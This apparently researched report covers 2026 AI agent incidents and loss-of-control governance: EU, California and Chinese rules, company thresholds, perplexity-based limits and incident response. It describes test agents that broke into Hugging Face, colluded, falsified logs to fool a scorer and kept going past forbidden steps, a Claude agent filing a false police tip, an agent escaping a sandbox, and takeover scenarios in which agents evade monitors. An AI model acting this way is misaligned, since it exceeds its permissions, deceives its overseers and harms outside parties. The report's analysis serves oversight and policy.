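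Anthropic disclosed more cases on 9 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and carry out tasks on random web pages, sent the police a made-up tip about an unsolved killing. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but did not mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". Other Claude models had exploited flaws in outside servers, and *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) reports that government sites were among those affected. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would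 catch such behaviour.

### METR's two risk assessments

Before the attack, METR had studied whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR judged that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them robust against serious efforts to find and remove them. It expected such deployments to become much more robust within months. The full report documents 44 incidents of misbehaviour by agents, which according to The Decoder came from across the major AI companies.

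The attack on Hugging Face fits this judgement fairly well. OpenAI had authorised each test run, but it had not permitted the agents to work together, and the people in charge did not know they were doing so. The group was not small, at about 1,200 agents, but it ran on computers that OpenAI provided and lost its main coordinators as soon as their runs ended. METR had assessed earlier models, so the attack is only a loose test of its forecast.

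The companies had a good deal of influence over that assessment too. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and they could remove confidential details. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of its safeguards and training. They also considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They worked only from that report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review, though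 it removed nothing. Their agreement is only modestly reassuring, because limited abilities won't keep the risk low once the models improve.

### Rival readings of the attack

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave the most alarming interpretation. Writing in August for herself and not for METR, she said that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks that in another six months, agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect them, and gain control of more of the company as its staff delegated more work to AI.

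"Halfway" is Cotra's impression, based on how many agents cooperated, how ambitious their projects were and how far they went to deceive. Nobody knows how much more of each a takeover would require. She also says that these agents were not trying very hard to hide from people. They falsified records to fool the scorer, but the same techniques could fool a human reader, and some of the altered records turned up in the transcripts that she and her colleagues studied.

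Her argument about the future is stronger. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle", because in six months agents with the same motives will be much better at finding holes. Amodei based his September warning about a botnet on a similar expectation.

Other people object to journalists describing the incident as an AI going "rogue", as in Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. Moody still takes the incidents seriously, and describes another in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board and imitated its administrator's name.

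The agents pursued an assigned goal by forbidden means, and some then adopted the goals of the group. Moody is right that the word "rogue" is misleading, because it suggests a system that has abandoned its job to pursue a purpose of its own, and most of the agents' activity served the goal of passing the test. But it would be just as misleading to say that they did what they were told, because their instructions allowed them to use only one flaw in one piece of software, and some gave up their chance of passing to help others.

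A third explanation is that weak isolation and broken tasks caused the incidents. Anthropic described its July incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which is reasonable because it had wrongly told the models they were in a simulation. Some of OpenAI's evidence also supports this explanation. In a later experiment, running the model with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Both findings come from OpenAI itself, and the second may be overstated because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack.

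Weak isolation and broken tasks helped cause the attack, but they don't explain why agents continued after writing that their actions were unauthorised. A company that fixed only its sandboxes would still have models that did this whenever they found a gap.

Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. This is hard to believe of the Hugging Face attack, because the victim detected it, announced it and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI said anything.

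The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took a more cautious view in its September brief. It called the attack one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to losing control, but did not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control might be. It also pointed out that people's success in stopping these agents does not show that they could stop more capable ones. The evidence best supports this cautious view. Estimating how often such attacks happen would require many more cases, and the panel notes that no single company or country sees enough of them.

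### Was it a loss of control?

By most definitions, these systems were agents. Anyone who assumed they were trying to pass the test could have predicted much of what they did. For example, the agent that coordinated much of the work hoped Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, and lost interest when other agents found no connection. The assumption doesn't explain why some agents sacrificed their own chances of passing, but a goal of helping the whole group pass does.

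Kenton and colleagues' stricter test is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. At least some agents in the transcripts seem to meet it. One prepared a risky experiment on the scorer but cancelled it after estimating that the experiment had a more than 10% chance of ruining the agent's own result and a less than 5% chance of being useful. Researchers could test this properly by telling a new group of agents that the scorer accepts any correct flag. If the agents submitted the flag and stopped, they had been after the score; if they kept investigating the scorer, some other tendency from training would be at work. Outsiders cannot run this experiment on the main model while OpenAI withholds access to it.

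The table applies the tests of control to the attack as well.

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does a goal predict what the agents did? | Yes | Most of their work served passing the test, or helping the group to pass |
| Would they have adapted if their actions had different effects? | Probably | Some changed course when a plan stopped looking useful, but nobody has run the experiment |
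| Did the people responsible notice in time? | No | OpenAI's full response came 11 days after the July message board appeared, and 68 days after the first note |
| Could people stop the agents without their cooperation? | Yes, once they noticed | Hugging Face cut off access, and OpenAI began ending the runs |
| Would the agents have obeyed a person's order to stop? | Unknown | The published accounts describe no such order |
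| Could people repair the damage? | Mostly | Hugging Face rebuilt its machines and replaced passwords, but nobody can be sure of erasing every copy of private data |
| Could the agents have survived a determined effort to remove them? | Unknown | Most of the coordinators' runs ended before anyone at OpenAI was looking for them |

Some of the agents paused when another agent posted "hold", and one dropped its objections to an unauthorised step when another agent wrote "go". If a person had ordered them to stop, they might have obeyed just as readily, or they might have treated the order as one more obstacle to passing the test. OpenAI could find out by posting an order to stop on a message board in a sealed-off copy of the test.

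The attack meets the UN panel's broader definition of a loss of control, because OpenAI's restrictions repeatedly failed to constrain the agents. It only partly meets the definition in the International AI Safety Report. The agents operated outside anyone's control for several days, but that definition also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and it was neither. A full loss of control requires ability, opportunity and propensity. The agents had the opportunity and a propensity to get round restrictions, so the main doubt is about their ability.

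In February 2026, before any of these incidents was public, the International AI Safety Report judged that sustained autonomous operation was beyond current systems. The attack weakens that judgement, because agents kept a shared project going for days and some passed their notes to others before their runs ended. But OpenAI was paying for the computers, and for most of that time nobody was trying to remove the agents. It would be much harder for agents to survive on machines they had obtained themselves while defenders searched for them, and no published incident from 2026 shows agents doing this.

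## Where laws and company policies draw the line

It is unclear whether OpenAI had a legal duty to tell a government about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Lawmakers' definitions differ widely, and they were written before anything like it had happened.

### What the official texts cover

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks. The others are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code describes loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition is close to the UN panel's broad one and, as Stix and colleagues note, does not imply that the loss is irreversible.

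Companies that sign the Code agree to assess and reduce all four risks and to report serious incidents. They have two days to make a first report of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the EU's AI Act obliges every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The Act also allows the European Commission to fine a provider or make it withdraw a model.

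California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, is also binding. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not define loss of control and counts it as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, that also counts, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

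The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so the law would apply only if the attack counted as deception. A lawyer could argue either side, because some agents falsified their command logs, but did so to fool an automated scorer during a test designed to provoke hacking. If the law did apply, OpenAI had until 4 August to report the attack, 15 days after tracing it to its own agents.

SB 53 has a larger gap because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a figure lawmakers used as a stand-in for ability. A more efficient developer can reach the same ability with fewer operations. SB 53 would not require anyone to report an incident involving a model below the limit, even if the incident hurt many people.

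China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee released in September 2025, is guidance without penalties. One of its principles is to keep AI trustworthy and prevent loss of control. It warns that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. But it also uses 失控, the Chinese word for loss of control, to describe knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons spreading to terrorists, which is misuse. Anyone comparing Chinese and Western policy by searching for the term would therefore count some passages about misuse.

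The broadest definition is in an American bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. Stix and colleagues quote its list of seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which meets the definition. The list includes acting contrary to instructions, operating beyond the intended scope and subverting shutdown mechanisms. The bill would require the Department of Energy to evaluate how likely such scenarios are.

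| Text | What counts as loss of control | Is it binding? | Is misuse separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Only the AI Act behind it | Yes, mostly under weapons and cyber offence |
| California's SB 53 | Undefined, but reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Yes | Partly. Help with weapons is separate, but autonomous crime could be either |
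| China's Framework 2.0 | AI gains resources, copies itself and competes with people for control | No | Yes, though one word covers both |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any of seven behaviours, such as acting contrary to instructions | No, it is a bill | Partly. Loss of control is one of several adverse incidents |

The security firm's agent that broke into an insurer's server and kept going after an order to stop would meet the bill's definition in several ways. It would arguably meet the Code's definition too, since the employee could not reliably direct it. In California it would not be a reportable loss of control, because nobody was hurt. A coding agent that rewrites its tests to make a program pass would also fit the bill's wording. If such cases had to be reported, officials would soon receive more reports than they could read.

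### Company thresholds

Developers write most of the rules about what they must do before an incident. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, they specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, test for those abilities, and use the results in decisions about development and release. Companies revise these policies often, so the table gives the date of each version it describes.

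| Policy | What the company measures | What triggers action | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | How much a model speeds up AI research | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": fully automated AI research | High: stronger security. Critical: no further development until adequate safeguards are specified | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
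| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | How far people rely on its models, what the models can reach, and whether they could act covertly | The models could plausibly carry out disastrous sabotage if they were inclined to | Publish a report arguing that the risk is low, and why | The chief executive and a designated safety officer |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | Whether a model understands its situation and can get round basic oversight | Without extra safeguards, the company can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control | Add safeguards, such as automated monitoring of written reasoning, and review the safety case | Internal governance councils |
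| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Whether a model enables catastrophic cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons | No threshold for loss of control | High risk: no release. Critical risk: stop development | Senior managers |

Meta's successor policy, from April 2026, added loss of control to the risks it assesses. OpenAI's 2025 framework names long-range autonomy, self-replication and undermining safeguards, but only as subjects for research, without thresholds. So a model could become very good at evading its monitors without crossing any threshold in that framework, as long as it was not much help with AI research, cyberattacks or weapons.

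All these thresholds are based mainly on ability, though Anthropic's also depends on access. Each company decides for itself whether a model has crossed its threshold. SB 53 adds some outside pressure by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still choose a lenient threshold or revise a strict one.

The voluntary accord that President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 does not fix this. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

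### Too early or too late

A threshold based on ability can trigger too early. Suppose developers build 20 models that can each work alone for a week, and only one of them would resist being shut down. A rule based on how long a model can work alone restricts all 20. Companies that see 19 harmless models held back will reasonably press for a higher threshold.

Waiting for bad behaviour has the opposite problem. An agent that disobeys an order once in 2,000 jobs has an 86% chance of getting through 300 test jobs without a violation. At 50 jobs a day, its first violation would come after about 40 days of use, on average. That is soon enough to learn about the problem if the violation is a deleted file. But if the agent copies itself to a machine nobody knows about, the company can no longer solve the problem by switching the agent off by the time it learns of it.

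Behaviour has nevertheless prompted some of the most drastic action so far. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an agent escaped from one of OpenAI's training sandboxes, and that in September the company stopped training and testing its strongest models. OpenAI says the pause hurt its position against competitors. The pause supports the use of behavioural triggers, because the company acted on what an agent had done without waiting for a score. It also shows their weakness, since the agent had already escaped the sandbox.

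Ability thresholds and violations suit different decisions. An ability threshold can safely be set low when it triggers only logging, approval gates and narrow permissions, because these measures are a small burden even if a company imposes them on 19 harmless models. Withdrawing a model from thousands of customers is expensive and needs stronger grounds, such as a violation that testers can reproduce. This approach works only if the lighter measures are in place before the first violation.

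### One agent under two policies

A hypothetical agent maintains databases and writes software. It can do a skilled engineer's full week of work, about 40 hours, without help. Public models would be able to do tasks of that length in about two months if the trend METR reported in November 2026 continued. The agent has completed 300 test jobs with no recorded disobedience.

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets no threshold for long-range autonomy, so an agent's ability to work unsupervised for a week would not trigger any requirements by itself. OpenAI would assess how much the agent helped its researchers. An agent that can do a week of a researcher's engineering work is probably as useful as a mid-career assistant, so OpenAI would probably rate it High for self-improvement. The main consequence would be tighter security to prevent theft of the model.

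Google DeepMind's framework also has a threshold for AI research, but it adds one for an agent's ability to work out how people are monitoring it and evade them. Testers would put the agent in a sandbox, tell it to complete a side task without alerting a monitor, and count its successes. If it often succeeded, Google would have to add monitoring or other safeguards, even if the agent had never evaded anyone except when told to. An agent that failed nearly every time would not meet this threshold, even if it could work for a week.

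The agent's clean record doesn't exempt it from either policy, nor should it, because 300 clean jobs don't rule out occasional disobedience. But the policies address different dangers. OpenAI's security measures would protect the model from theft but do little about a model that misbehaves on the company's own servers. Google's monitoring addresses that misbehavior directly, but only if the agent's written reasoning still reflects what it does. The UK AI Security Institute has found that models are becoming harder to monitor, so that assumption is less safe than it was in 2025.

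A third company could avoid both procedures by taking neither measurement, and might release the same agent months earlier. This is one of the main arguments for a limit that all companies share.

### A shared limit based on perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower score is better. If a model gives the words that come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the surprise is 1, 2 and 3 bits, or 2 bits on average. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average, which here is 4, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. The average surprise is called the loss, so a limit on loss is also a limit on perplexity.

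Under one proposal, AI companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Developers measure loss, a model's prediction error, after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text. Pachocki argues that most later techniques only harness the intelligence this stage produces. He published OpenAI's loss scores going back to GPT-3.5, although they show competitors where the company stands.

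In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. They also argue that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind.

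As Constantin points out, the essay does not give a figure for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. Perplexity also doesn't compare a model with people, and a score of 4 doesn't show whether a model can run a company or hide from its operators. A limit relative to human ability would require predicting which abilities appear at which score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody had made such predictions.

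Don't Worry About the Vase supports publishing perplexity scores but objects to relying on them for two reasons. First, companies split text into units differently and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Second, the scores leave out everything done after pretraining. OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its products improved enormously. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

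Ajeya Cotra of METR called the measure a natural one to track and to build limits around. A METR colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought it much better than computing power, because AI research is speeding up largely through more efficient use of the same computers. SB 53's 10²⁶ figure is a good example of the problem with using computing power.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published loss figures for Anthropic's models, welcomed the idea of shared measures and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool. He wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

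The most concrete objection is that training loss doesn't capture the reinforcement learning done after pretraining. The figures below come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). The right-hand column is a combined ability score, where higher is better.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
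|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网 reports evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. OpenAI blamed the July attack on impossible tasks and training that had reinforced cheating, which fits this concern.

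Kaplan would track three more things: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", so they disagree less than the headlines suggested. The ability to evade monitoring is the most relevant of the three to loss of control, but a model could distort that measurement by holding back in a test. Perplexity is harder for the model to fake because developers measure it before most of the training that teaches a model to recognise tests, though the company can still manipulate it.

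Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Among openly published reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If this held for the leading companies, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a limit. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown a limit could produce, and doubts that the result would apply to those companies, because if they were barred from better pretraining they would put more effort into everything else. An extra 11 months would be valuable to people working on monitoring. But Altman and Brockman want developers to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit, and a limit on perplexity alone would let models become more capable before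 that work was finished.

### After control is lost

Limits and thresholds are meant to prevent incidents, and reporting rules mostly apply afterward. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes what authorities should do during an incident. The plan uses the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, so it covers catastrophes but not smaller incidents such as an agent deleting a database.

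Authorities would first contain the system by cutting off what it needs to keep running, which could include data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. They would then find and remove it before restoring any of these. If they reconnected the network too soon, a dormant copy on a device could restart the incident.

How officials contain an incident depends on whether the system is working against them. For accidental cases, such as thousands of trading agents draining a market faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. An adversarial system would adapt to any fixed response, so officials would escalate in deliberate, authorised steps. The plan has three classes of severity.

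| Class | If the system resists | If the cause is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular machines, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying it computers, acting with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and other critical infrastructure | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries |

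The response to the July attack stayed within class 0, since Hugging Face locked the agents out and OpenAI ended their runs. The botnet that Amodei warned about in September would probably need a class 1 response, because no single company could switch it off.

A class 2 response could be worse than many of the incidents it was meant to stop. Gruetzemacher writes that losing power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. The plan therefore recommends investing in food supplies, medicines and backup power, partly because officials are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know people can survive it. These investments would also help in a war or a solar storm, so they are easier to justify than most measures aimed only at AI.

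The plan deliberately leaves out detection and verification, although slow detection was a large part of what went wrong in July. An official who shut down a region's internet on a false alarm would cause a disaster herself, so she would need to be more certain of what was happening before taking more drastic measures.

Someone must also have the authority to act. The European Commission can make a provider withdraw a model, but that would not remove copies from hijacked machines. Under SB 53, California's emergency office receives reports but gets no power to switch anything off. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers could be built now with little political difficulty, but that national security officials must settle in advance who may order the harsher measures. A sensible first step would be to legally require cloud companies to cut off a customer's machines within minutes of an official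 order, and to hold regular night-time drills to test whether they can.
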